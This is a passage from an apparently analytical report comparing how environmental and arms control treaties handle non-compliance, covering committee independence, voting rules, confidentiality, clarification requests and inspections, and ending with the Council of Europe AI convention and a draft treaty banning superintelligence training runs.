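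| Required expertise | None | Climate change and a relevant field, with legal experience for the enforcement branch | Science, technology, socio-economics or law | The Convention's subject matter, with some lawyers |
| Vote if consensus fails | No rule of its own | Three-quarters, plus two separate majorities in the enforcement branch | Three-quarters | No rule of its own |

The Aarhus committee is the furthest from government control, although only the Parties can elect its members. Its chair, Áine Ryall, is a law professor in Ireland, and another member, Eleanor Sharpston, used to advise the EU's top court. Neither depends on an environment ministry for her salary.

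Members of the Paris committee also serve in their "individual expert capacity", but if one resigns, that member's government names the replacement, according to the rules of procedure in UNFCCC's *Report of the committee to facilitate implementation and promote compliance* (2022). The government may instead offer the seat to an expert from another country in its region. Under Kyoto, the committee itself can fill a vacancy with somebody from the same group of countries, so the departing member's government has no special claim to the seat.

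### Oaths and conflicts of interest

Before taking their seats, members of Kyoto's compliance committee swear in writing to act "honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously". They also promise to disclose any conflict of interest and to keep confidential information secret even after they leave. UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) lets any Party submit evidence that a member is biased. After hearing the member's side, the full committee can remove the member from the case. For a serious violation, it can suspend the member or ask the Conference of the Parties to revoke the membership.

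Members of the Paris committee sign a similar declaration and must withdraw from any matter in which they have a conflict of interest. However, the Paris rules don't give Parties a procedure for challenging a member, so the system relies mostly on members disclosing their own conflicts.

In December 2009, a month after losing its Kyoto Protocol case over its 1990 emissions baseline, Croatia objected to the involvement of Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member of the compliance committee. He had been on the EU delegation at the 2006 climate talks in Nairobi, where the EU expressed a reservation about letting Croatia use its extra baseline emissions under Kyoto. Croatia called this an "evident conflict of interest" and repeated the point in its appeal.

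Kuokkanen had helped discuss and draft the preliminary finding but had not voted on it, because the full member, Sebastian Oberthür, was there to vote, according to a UNFCCC background note (2010). In 2010 the committee agreed that serving on a national delegation is not in itself a conflict of interest, though it could become one in some circumstances, according to its annual report (UNFCCC, 2010). It also said that Parties should raise objections as early as possible and no later than the hearing.

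Croatia raised its objection well after that point. The committee noted that Croatia had known the relevant facts since the start of the case, and left the matter to the Conference of the Parties, which was due to hear the appeal. Croatia then withdrew the appeal, so nobody ruled on whether Kuokkanen should have stepped aside. The deadline for objections is sensible, since otherwise a government could hold one back in case it lost. But Croatia's objection was fairly strong, because Kuokkanen had attended a climate conference for the EU and his delegation had taken a position on the question that the branch later had to decide.

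A rule against any involvement by negotiators would exclude many of the people who know these treaties best. Jacob Werksman, who co-chaired the Paris committee in 2025, had long negotiated for the European Commission and also wrote the 1996 analysis of Russia's ozone case. Christina Voigt, a law professor, had negotiated for Norway. Under a footnote in the Paris rules, the committee should apply the rules on conduct in a way that respects members' duties as civil servants, but the footnote doesn't explain what should happen if those duties conflict with independence. For example, a ministry lawyer who criticises the ministry's climate report in committee may have to explain the criticism to a superior.

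The treaties also differ in how they treat members whose own country has a case. The Montreal rules keep such a member out of drafting and adopting the recommendation. The Paris rules require members to withdraw if they have a personal or financial interest, or anything else incompatible with impartiality, but they don't mention nationality. In early October 2025 the committee had a Czech member and alternates from Poland and Sweden, according to the UNFCCC. All three countries had open cases because the EU had not yet filed its climate plan.

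This probably did little harm, since it took little judgement to see that a plan was missing. A strict nationality rule would also have been awkward that April, when the committee opened cases on most of the Parties. It needs ten of its 12 members for a quorum, and most of them would have had to leave the room for part of the discussion. Nationality will matter more if the committee starts to decide whose reports contain "significant and persistent inconsistencies".

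### Empty seats

Governments do not always fill the seats they have reserved for themselves. In 2025 the Kyoto committee had three vacancies among its 40 members and alternates (UNFCCC, 2025). Developed countries had not nominated an alternate for the facilitative branch, and Eastern European countries had not nominated one for the enforcement branch. One full member's seat on the enforcement branch had also been empty since a resignation in 2024. Another 11 members and alternates were to stay on until the Parties elected their successors.

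Alternates can step in for missing members, so vacancies rarely stop the work. The Kyoto Parties also changed the rules to let members stay in office after their terms end, so that a branch doesn't lose its quorum for lack of nominations. Keeping the same members is less of a problem for a committee that is closing down than for one with a growing caseload. The Paris committee had two empty alternate seats in October 2025 and asked governments to fill them urgently. By July 2026 it had all 24 members and alternates, according to the UNFCCC.

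### How many members can block a decision?

Every committee in the table tries to decide by consensus, which gives each member some power to delay. The Paris rules limit that power by allowing a three-quarters vote, but only after the committee's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, jointly decide that all efforts to reach consensus have failed. Either co-chair can therefore delay a vote by insisting on more talks, even when nine of the 12 members support the decision.

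The committee can also take some decisions by email between meetings. A proposal passes if nobody objects within three weeks, but a single member who maintains an objection can postpone it to the next meeting. The committee meets three times a year, so the delay could last several months.

If the members vote, the co-chairs put forward the version of the decision they think has the most support. The committee's report must then include the result and any comments from those who lost. Its July 2026 report gives no vote count on whether to name the silent Parties, so the members apparently postponed that question without voting.

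If all members are present and vote, three opponents can block a decision in a Kyoto branch, and two can be enough in the enforcement branch if both are from developed countries. Blocking a decision takes four opponents on the Paris committee and on each of the 15-member Rotterdam, Stockholm and Minamata committees. Attendance matters most under the Stockholm rules, which require the support of four-fifths of all members, not just of those voting. If three of the 15 are absent, the remaining 12 must all agree.

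A high voting threshold protects governments from a hostile majority, but it can also prevent a committee from reaching a decision, as happened in 2006 when the Kyoto Protocol's facilitative branch considered late reports.

### Do independent members reach different results?

There is little systematic evidence on whether a committee's membership affects its results. Comparing the committees directly is not very informative because they differ in so many other ways. The Aarhus committee's independent members have found breaches by the EU and the UK, two of the treaty's most powerful Parties. But those findings followed complaints from campaign groups, which a committee without a public trigger would not have received.

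The Montreal committee, made up of governments, has also confronted powerful countries, as when it recommended the 1995 package that Russia opposed. Its job is easier in one respect, because it usually compares a reported tonnage with a fixed limit. The Aarhus committee must decide what its treaty means, for example whether ministers drafting a bill have to consult the public. A government's representative would have an interest in the answer, since the same interpretation could apply at home. Independence therefore probably matters more for interpreting a treaty than for checking numbers.

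### What outsiders can see

All four committees draft their decisions in private. They differ in how much they reveal before and afterwards.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris | Aarhus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General business | Closed to the public | Public | Mostly open to registered observers | Public |
| Discussion with the country concerned | Closed to the public | Public by default | Private in practice | Public by default |
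| The country's written submissions | Available to other Parties on request | Public by default, sometimes after a delay | Publishable unless marked confidential, but mostly unpublished | Public by default |
| What the committee publishes about a case | A report naming the country | A reasoned decision naming the country | Usually totals and a list of obstacles without names | Findings naming the country |

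Kyoto's rules put the burden on whoever wants secrecy. A branch can close a meeting only for "overriding reasons", and a government must identify which parts of its submission it wants to keep from the public. Outside organisations may send in factual and technical information. The final decision lists the members who took part, so a government or a journalist can check for conflicts of interest. The committee kept its meetings open until the end of its active work. The full committee and both branches met in public in the period covered by its 2025 annual report (UNFCCC, 2025).

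The Paris committee opens only part of its meetings to observers. In July 2026, 11 observers registered: seven from four Parties, one from a state outside the Agreement, one from the UN Development Programme and two from a single non-governmental organisation. They could attend a presentation on how experts review countries' reports, but not the discussion of individual cases, the adoption of the meeting's report, or parts of the discussions on missing documents, common problems and the budget. The committee's rules require it to post recordings of the open parts online unless it decides otherwise, but these contain little about any particular country.

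As written, the Paris rules are more open than this. When the committee opens a case, it must warn the government that the committee may publish any information not marked confidential. A decision on measures must name the Party and its representative, summarise what happened and explain the committee's reasons. The committee must include the decision in its annual report, except for anything the Party has marked confidential, and attach the Party's comments.

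The 2025 annual report nevertheless describes consultations with four Parties without naming them. "Dialogue" is the first item on the committee's list of possible measures, so arguably it should have named all four. The committee could reply that it had only held conversations and had not yet adopted a decision on measures. In July 2026 it was still planning to "advance its reflections" on which measures to use. It can largely avoid the duty to publish names as long as it makes no formal decisions.

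The public registry shows which governments are late, so anonymity doesn't hide this. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) could report that Oman had published its plan since the July 2026 meeting. But outsiders cannot find out how each government explained the delay, or whether it replied at all.

The Aarhus committee, by contrast, may keep information confidential only under a few exceptions listed in its founding decision. This openness has let outsiders such as Schneider and Andrusevych compile findings from 2004 to 2025 and arrange them by treaty article, so that campaigners and lawyers can look up how the committee has interpreted a rule. Nobody could build a similar guide from the Paris committee's list of obstacles, because the list does not connect any explanation to a country or an outcome.

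The Montreal committee holds its discussions in private but publishes the names of the countries involved, and often their figures and explanations. Outsiders can therefore see how little evidence Mali had for its higher baseline.

### Secret from whom?

The Montreal Protocol's confidentiality rules deal mainly with business information. If a country has only one factory making a chemical, publishing the national production figure would reveal that company's output to its competitors. In 1989 the Parties agreed that a government could mark such data as confidential, in which case the secretariat publishes it only in totals that combine several countries. Another Party can still see the original figures if it applies in writing and promises to keep them secret.

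The Aarhus committee gives its strongest protection to complainants who fear persecution, and must hide their identity from every Party. Other information can be confidential if it falls under the Convention's exceptions, which include trade secrets, intellectual property, the interests of third parties, international relations, national defence and public security.

A government could therefore give the Aarhus committee a military document in confidence. But the list was originally written as grounds for officials to refuse citizens' requests for information, and the committee's rules do not keep the document from other governments. If the document relates to a recommendation to the Meeting of the Parties, any Party can ask to see it and need only keep it confidential. The Montreal rules contain a very similar provision. A company may be able to accept foreign officials knowing its output,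 but a defence ministry could hardly accept the same rule for the location of a radar station, because the Parties may include the country the radar is used to monitor.

Kyoto's rules would suit military secrets even less. The enforcement branch can withhold information that a Party has provided until the branch's decision becomes final, which might take a year. That gives a government time to correct an error before the public sees it, but a weakness in a weapon could remain dangerous to reveal for decades.

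The Paris Agreement has one sentence on confidentiality, which requires everyone involved to protect "information received in confidence" (UNFCCC). The rules of procedure add a secure website and a promise of secrecy from members, but they don't set classification levels, require background checks or limit a sensitive file to the members who need it. A government that submitted details of its air defences would have to trust all the committee's members and alternates, who in October 2025 included nationals of Russia, Poland, China, Japan and the UK.

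These rules are reasonable for what the committees normally handle, since emissions inventories and late climate plans rarely contain military secrets. When national security came up under the Montreal Protocol, Israel could explain itself without revealing secrets, but Somalia needed its intelligence agency's records, and assurances about confidentiality did not settle its officials' doubts. Weapons inspectors, who expect to handle secrets, work under much more detailed rules.

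### Candour and pressure

A private procedure should make governments more honest. In some replies to the Paris committee, governments blamed the institutions that were supposed to help them, and a government that depends on such an institution for its next grant might not want to do so publicly. Officials may also find it easier to admit to political instability, or to ministries that don't share data, when they won't be named.

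But privacy has not been enough to make governments come forward. The Paris committee's recent reports record no self-referrals, and some Parties ignored its letters even though its reports had not named them. Kyoto's more public procedure was no better at attracting self-referrals. Governments do explain themselves to the Montreal committee, whose reports name them, but they often want something in return, such as a revised baseline or more time to comply.

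Publicity matters most when a committee cannot impose penalties. Published findings give journalists, opposition politicians and campaign groups something to use against a government, and they let a court or another ministry see the problem. The Aarhus record suggests that this pressure is often too weak. Most of the early findings on access to courts led to no progress, although they were public. The results might have been even worse if the findings had been secret, but there is no comparable group of secret cases to test this.

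Privacy is most justified for a government's explanation of why a document is missing, which may be embarrassing or politically sensitive. There is much less reason to keep the missing document itself secret, since the public registry already shows that it is missing. The Paris committee could publish the name and status of every Party with an open case, and keep governments' explanations confidential if they ask. Its rules already let a Party mark information as confidential. Many governments might then mark everything, but the committee could still publish its anonymous list of obstacles, and outsiders would at least know which governments had replied.

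## How do arms control treaties clarify suspected breaches without a court?

Environmental compliance committees mostly work from figures and documents that governments submit, but arms control treaties also have to deal with governments that may be hiding a weapon. The main multilateral arms control treaties let a Party send another a clarification request, a formal question about conduct that looks like a breach, and set out what can happen if the answer is unconvincing.

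| Treaty | Time to answer | If the answer fails | On-site inspection | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No fixed limit, but a meeting of all Parties within 60 days of a request | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Only if the Council starts an investigation | 2 meetings, 1 complaint |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | Executive Council, then a special conference | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council stop it | Several requests, no challenge inspection |
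| Mine Ban Convention | 28 days | Meeting of the Parties | Needs a majority of the Parties voting | Informal cases, no fact-finding mission |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 48 hours | Executive Council | Needs 30 of the Council's 51 votes | Not in force |

Most of these deadlines are far shorter than environmental ones. A government has five months to reply to an Aarhus complaint, which would be enough time to empty a secret laboratory.

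### Mistakes in declarations

Many questions under these treaties concern paperwork, and governments settle them quietly. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires Parties to declare their imports and exports of certain chemicals and the factories that handle them. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, compare the trade figures. These can differ because an exporter counts a shipment in December and the importer counts it in January, or because two customs services treat mixtures differently. When the figures differ, the staff write to both governments, which check their records. The ozone secretariat handled Zambia's double counting in much the same way.

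A government may also admit that it cannot keep a promise. Belarus missed its 2008 deadline under the Mine Ban Convention for destroying its stockpile, which included more than three million mines that are dangerous to dismantle. The EU paid for their destruction, and Belarus finished in 2017 without anyone having to decide whether it had acted in bad faith.

Syria's case shows how problems with a declaration can become an accusation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but inspectors found gaps in the declaration and traces of chemicals Syria had not declared. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly over the next decade without resolving most of the questions. Inspectors got much better cooperation only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

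### Cuba and the crop pest

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Article V obliges the Parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, and later conferences added a procedure. A Party can raise a concern privately. It can also ask one of the treaty's three depositaries (Russia, the UK and the United States) to convene a formal consultative meeting of all the Parties. An informal meeting to settle the arrangements must take place within 30 days of the request, and the formal meeting within 60, according to UN Geneva.

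Cuba was the first country to use the Biological Weapons Convention's procedure for formal consultative meetings. In October 1996 an American anti-narcotics plane crossed the island with permission, and Cuba reported seeing it release a cloud of smoke. That December Cuba found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that eats crops. It asked the United States for an explanation, received one in February and rejected it. The US State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June 1997 Cuba asked Russia to convene a meeting.

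The Parties met for three days that August, and each side had half an hour to present its case. According to a news report archived by FAS, the chair, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said afterwards that the meeting had not been able to establish a causal link between the flight and the insects. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some Parties thought questions remained open, while others held that the meeting itself had fulfilled the duty to consult.

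About a dozen governments then sent in technical comments. In December Soutar reported that "a definitive conclusion" had not been possible, partly because the subject was complex and time had passed. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, argues that more expertise would not have helped, because any conclusion needed the agreement of both Cuba and the United States. Cuba had asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed. The United States could have sought independent DNA analysis to find out where the insects came from, but did not.

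### Russia and the laboratories in Ukraine

The second case began after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States had long paid for work on dangerous pathogens in former Soviet countries, originally to stop weapons and expertise from spreading. Russia alleged that the Ukrainian laboratories were part of a military programme and raised the claim at the UN Security Council three times. On 13 June it put formal questions to the United States and demanded a reply within ten days. On the tenth day, the United States replied that the documents attached to the questions were barely readable and asked for better copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a consultative meeting.

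The meeting opened on 26 August, two days before the deadline, and the 89 Parties present did most of their work in private from 5 to 9 September. In its working paper for the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), Russia said it had recovered more than two thousand pages of documents about research in 46 laboratories. Zanders found that many of the documents had been on public websites for years. Ukraine and the United States answered the questions they had received, but Russia kept adding new ones. When the September session began, the Russian delegation was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

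The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) says that the Parties reached no consensus. The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but also said that it had no mandate or resources to investigate. The evidence for Russia's allegations was poor, and Zanders treats them as false. But a meeting that needs the accuser's consent to reach a finding cannot clear an innocent government or expose a guilty one.

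### Referral to the Security Council

Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets any Party take a suspected breach to the Security Council, which may investigate. All Parties must cooperate with an investigation, but the treaty does not say how one would work. Russia filed the first complaint under Article VI on 24 October 2022. Russia proposed a commission of the Council's members, which would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had less than a month to report.

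On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, France, the UK and the United States voted against it, and the ten other members abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

It is disputed whether the three votes against also counted as vetoes. Zanders considers the proposal procedural, which would mean no permanent member could veto it, but lawyers for at least one permanent member disagreed. If they are right, any of the five permanent members can block an investigation of itself or an ally.

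In 2017 Russia vetoed the Security Council's renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, ending its investigation. In June 2018 the Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. This avoided the veto, although any binding sanctions would still need the Security Council. Environmental treaties seldom depend on the Council for penalties, because their Parties decide on them themselves.

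### Talks on a compliance mechanism

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. In 2022 the Parties created a working group to try again on compliance and six other subjects, with 60 days of meetings over four years. It too decides by consensus.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group's main recommendation on compliance so far is to set up another working group. According to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the new group would study inspections, mandatory declarations and ways of investigating allegations quickly while protecting national security information. It would normally report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

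Governments may not adopt even this modest plan. In February 2026 they disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of August they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the report, including nearly all the topics for the new group. But any government can still reject an agreed paragraph until all of them adopt the whole text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding".

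The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the session that artificial intelligence could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). Even if the session succeeds, the Parties will probably have to rely on the existing consultation procedure for several years.

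### Chemical weapons: the Navalny questions

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Party that receives a clarification request must answer within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how that information resolves it. The requesting Party can also ask through the Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, which forwards the request within 24 hours. The Party that receives it again has ten days to answer.

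If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for more information, have a group of experts examine the available evidence and hold a special session. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the Party can ask for a special conference of all the Parties, which can refer the case to the Security Council (Meier and Kelle, 2021).

Governments used the shorter route after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. Laboratories in several countries identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists developed. In October 2021, 45 Parties sent Russia four questions. In a statement published as OPCW's *Agenda 9d* (2021), the British delegation said that Russia's reply "made no attempt to answer" them.

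The deadline could make governments reply without making their replies informative. Russia sent its own questions to France, Germany, Sweden and the UK on 7 October. In a paper published by the OPCW (2021), Russia acknowledged that all four had replied on time but called their answers "bereft of substance".

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in poisonous frogs. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) reports that Russia "categorically rejected" this and said it was ready for a fact-based expert discussion. This time the five governments went through the Executive Council. The OPCW sent Russia their request on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied on 13 March, again within the limit (OPCW, 2026).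 In a statement also published by the OPCW (2026), Germany told the Council that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared weapons programme in addition to Novichok.

Russia has faced some political consequences. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, losing to Poland and Estonia with 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). But governments could have voted the same way without any clarification procedure.

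### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

A Party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another Party's territory without waiting for answers, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The accused government learns which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, and must let them into the area within 108 hours of their arrival.

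No Party had ever used this power by February 2026, when Russia's critics made their accusation. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist and former head of the OPCW's laboratory, doubts it would have helped. He thinks somebody probably made the epibatidine in an ordinary laboratory and could easily have removed the traces before inspectors arrived. An inspection is better suited to finding a factory or a stockpile, which is harder to move.

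An accuser also has to name a site, which may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared and may request an inspection in return. Governments also have less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the UK invited OPCW experts to collect samples there. The experts could confirm which poison the attackers had used without entering Russia, but this did not show who had made it.

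FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on Russia, criticised the OPCW's members for relying on statements and clarification requests and urged them to seek an investigation. The criticism has some merit, because a power that governments never use is less of a threat. The possibility of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but that can't be measured from a record with no inspections.

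### Checking a site without seeing everything

Governments would not open military sites if inspectors could look at everything, so negotiators developed "managed access", which lets the host hide what is irrelevant to the accusation. If inspectors suspect that a missile factory also holds nerve agent, for example, the host may put away papers, cover the missile parts and log off the computers. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random, or let only one inspector into a particularly sensitive room.

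The host can also ask the inspectors to restrict their chemical analysis so that the equipment shows only whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. This keeps the factory's other materials, such as a secret rocket fuel, confidential. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way, for example by opening a covered container enough to show that it holds no chemicals.

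Strict rules also protect what the inspectors learn. The OPCW classifies sensitive information at three levels and gives staff only what they need for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes between the organisation and a Party over leaks. Environmental committees do not have such elaborate confidentiality rules.

Managed access works best when inspectors know what they are looking for and a test can give a yes-or-no answer. Epibatidine is not on the treaty's lists, so the restricted analysis would have missed it. The method would be even harder to apply to biological weapons, because a laboratory may legitimately keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine. Inspectors could confirm that the pathogen was there and still disagree about its purpose.

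### The mine ban's cooperative committee

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines and requires Parties to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. Under Article 8, a Party can ask another to clarify its compliance by sending a request through the UN secretary-general, and the other Party has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the next Meeting of the Parties, or to a special meeting if at least a third of the Parties agree.

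The Meeting can send up to nine experts to investigate for up to 14 days, by a majority vote if necessary. The host may protect sensitive equipment and areas much as it could under managed access. No government formally used this route in the treaty's first 25 years. Thailand then turned to Article 8 in 2025, after mines injured its soldiers near the Cambodian border. It accused Cambodia of laying new mines, and Cambodia denied it. As with the Espoo complaints, the two countries were already in a border conflict.

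In 2014 the Parties created a gentler body, the Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of the Meeting's president and four other governments. When a report suggests that a Party has used mines, the committee considers whether the report is credible, talks to the government and recommends next steps to the Parties. It is meant to help in a "supportive and amicable manner", and it cannot inspect or penalise anyone. This makes it the arms control body most like an environmental compliance committee.

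The committee's early cases concerned South Sudan, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen. Yemen was the easiest to discuss because its government had admitted in 2013 that troops laid mines near the capital in 2011. The committee could ask about the promised investigation and clearance, until civil war made both very difficult. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Ukrainian forces had scattered mines around the city of Izium while Russia occupied it. Ukraine said it would examine the reports. The committee could keep asking Ukraine about them, but it had no means of checking the answers.

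The treaty's most serious recent withdrawals had little to do with the committee. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice of withdrawal because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so all five were out by late February 2026. They had generally kept the rules and, unlike Belarus when it left the Aarhus Convention, were not escaping an adverse finding.

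Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a Party at war remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, and several Parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. A committee that helps governments comply can do little for a government that believes compliance endangers its survival.

### Intent, secret evidence and shared data

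The Montreal committee can tell from tonnage alone that a country has exceeded its HFC limit, whether or not the country meant to. In arms control, whether an activity breaches a treaty often depends on its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows pathogens in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so Russia and Ukraine could agree that a laboratory held a particular strain and still disagree about whether holding it broke the treaty. Offering training or money would settle many environmental cases, but it does not answer an accusation of cheating. To accept the offer as a remedy, the accused state would have to admit that something was wrong.

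The accusing government's best evidence may also come from spies or satellites. Other governments have to take its word unless it publishes that evidence, which may help the suspect hide a breach better next time.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reduces this problem with a worldwide network of stations that detect earthquakes, sound waves and radioactive particles. All the treaty's members can see the data, so a government can question a suspicious event without revealing its own sources. The other government would have 48 hours to explain. If a member requested an inspection, the Executive Council would have 96 hours from receiving the request to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to approve. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents win a vote to stop it.

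Governments have not been able to use this procedure because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, India, Russia and the United States. Most of the monitoring stations already operate, however, and they detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion produces signals that a government cannot easily suppress, but work on a pathogen inside a closed laboratory may produce no such signals.

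## What do existing AI treaty texts and proposals say about non-compliance?

The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024), the first international treaty devoted to AI, creates no compliance committee and was not yet in force in late 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

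Parties have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, so anyone checking compliance would have to judge them by different standards.

### Reports to a Conference

Article 23 of the Council of Europe's AI convention makes a Conference of the Parties responsible for follow-up. The Conference can identify problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and hold public hearings. Its recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The Council's secretary general must convene the Conference if a majority of the Parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. A single Party cannot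 require a meeting, whereas Cuba and Russia were each able to do so under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Under Article 24, each Party must report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The Conference decides the format and process. The article sets no interval for later reports and no consequence for missing one. Under the Basel Convention, many reports were missing even though the deadline was fixed and annual.

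Article 29 requires two Parties that disagree about the convention to negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, and neither can force the other into court. If both agree, they can take the matter to the Conference, which can only advise them.

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves most compliance checking to national bodies. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent body that oversees compliance and has enough powers, expertise and money. A government can give the job to an existing data protection or equality authority. People whose rights an AI system has violated must also be able to complain to a national authority, but they cannot complain to an international committee, as people can under the Aarhus Convention. In Council of Europe member states, they could still go to the European Court of Human Rights, which would apply the European Convention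 on Human Rights rather than the AI treaty.

The Conference's only power resembling a penalty is to restrict the participation of a Party that has lost its Council of Europe membership for serious violations of the organisation's basic principles. A similar rule applies to Parties from outside the organisation. A government would not face these restrictions merely for ignoring the AI convention.

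### Could the Conference add a committee?

The Conference must adopt rules of procedure within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, and these rules must make follow-up effective. The Conference could probably use them to set up a compliance committee, though it is not required to. Article 23 also lets it propose ways to bring in outside experts.

The Parties must adopt the rules by consensus, so one reluctant government could block a committee, as happened for years under the Rotterdam Convention. The twelve-month deadline and a fairly like-minded membership may make agreement easier than it was there. Creating a committee later by amendment would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only once every Party has accepted it, with no opt-out like the one in Rotterdam's annex.

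### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. A Party also does not have to apply it to other activities that protect national security, on the understanding that the Party respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The text has no procedure for testing a government's claim that, for example, a police surveillance system is a matter of national security. The Conference could recommend an interpretation, but the government could ignore it.

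Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption covers much of the work that worries people who want limits on frontier AI, because a company may train and study a powerful model for months before releasing it.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the convention, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe (2026)). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after that. Even if four more governments had ratified it on 24 October,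 it could not have taken effect before February 2027. On that timetable, the Conference would have until February 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first reports would be due by February 2029.

China has not signed the convention. It did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if the Parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

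*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is far stricter. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and call their numerical limits guesses.

Article IV bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's arithmetic steps). The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³. Before starting a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a Party must report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run can go ahead, but the agency can extend its review repeatedly. It can also order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities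 or behaviour.

The agency would monitor only groups of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would reach the reporting threshold in about two weeks but would take about four years to reach the level at which training is banned. A company could therefore carry out a reportable run on unmonitored chips, and the agency would depend on someone reporting it, much as the Montreal committee depends on national reports.

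The draft does more than most treaties to encourage people to report breaches. Governments must protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and mistreating a whistleblower is itself a breach. A government that discovers a training run above the limit must halt it and report it, which makes self-referral compulsory, but the government gets little in return for reporting. If the agency decides that a declared run broke the treaty, it must give all the Parties enough information to judge for themselves, so a government that reports a breach may expose its own companies' methods.

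### From a question to a military strike

Under Article XI, a Party that suspects another of a breach sends it a notice, with copies to the agency's head and its Executive Council. The other Party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the Council can collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It can also approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, and the host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours.

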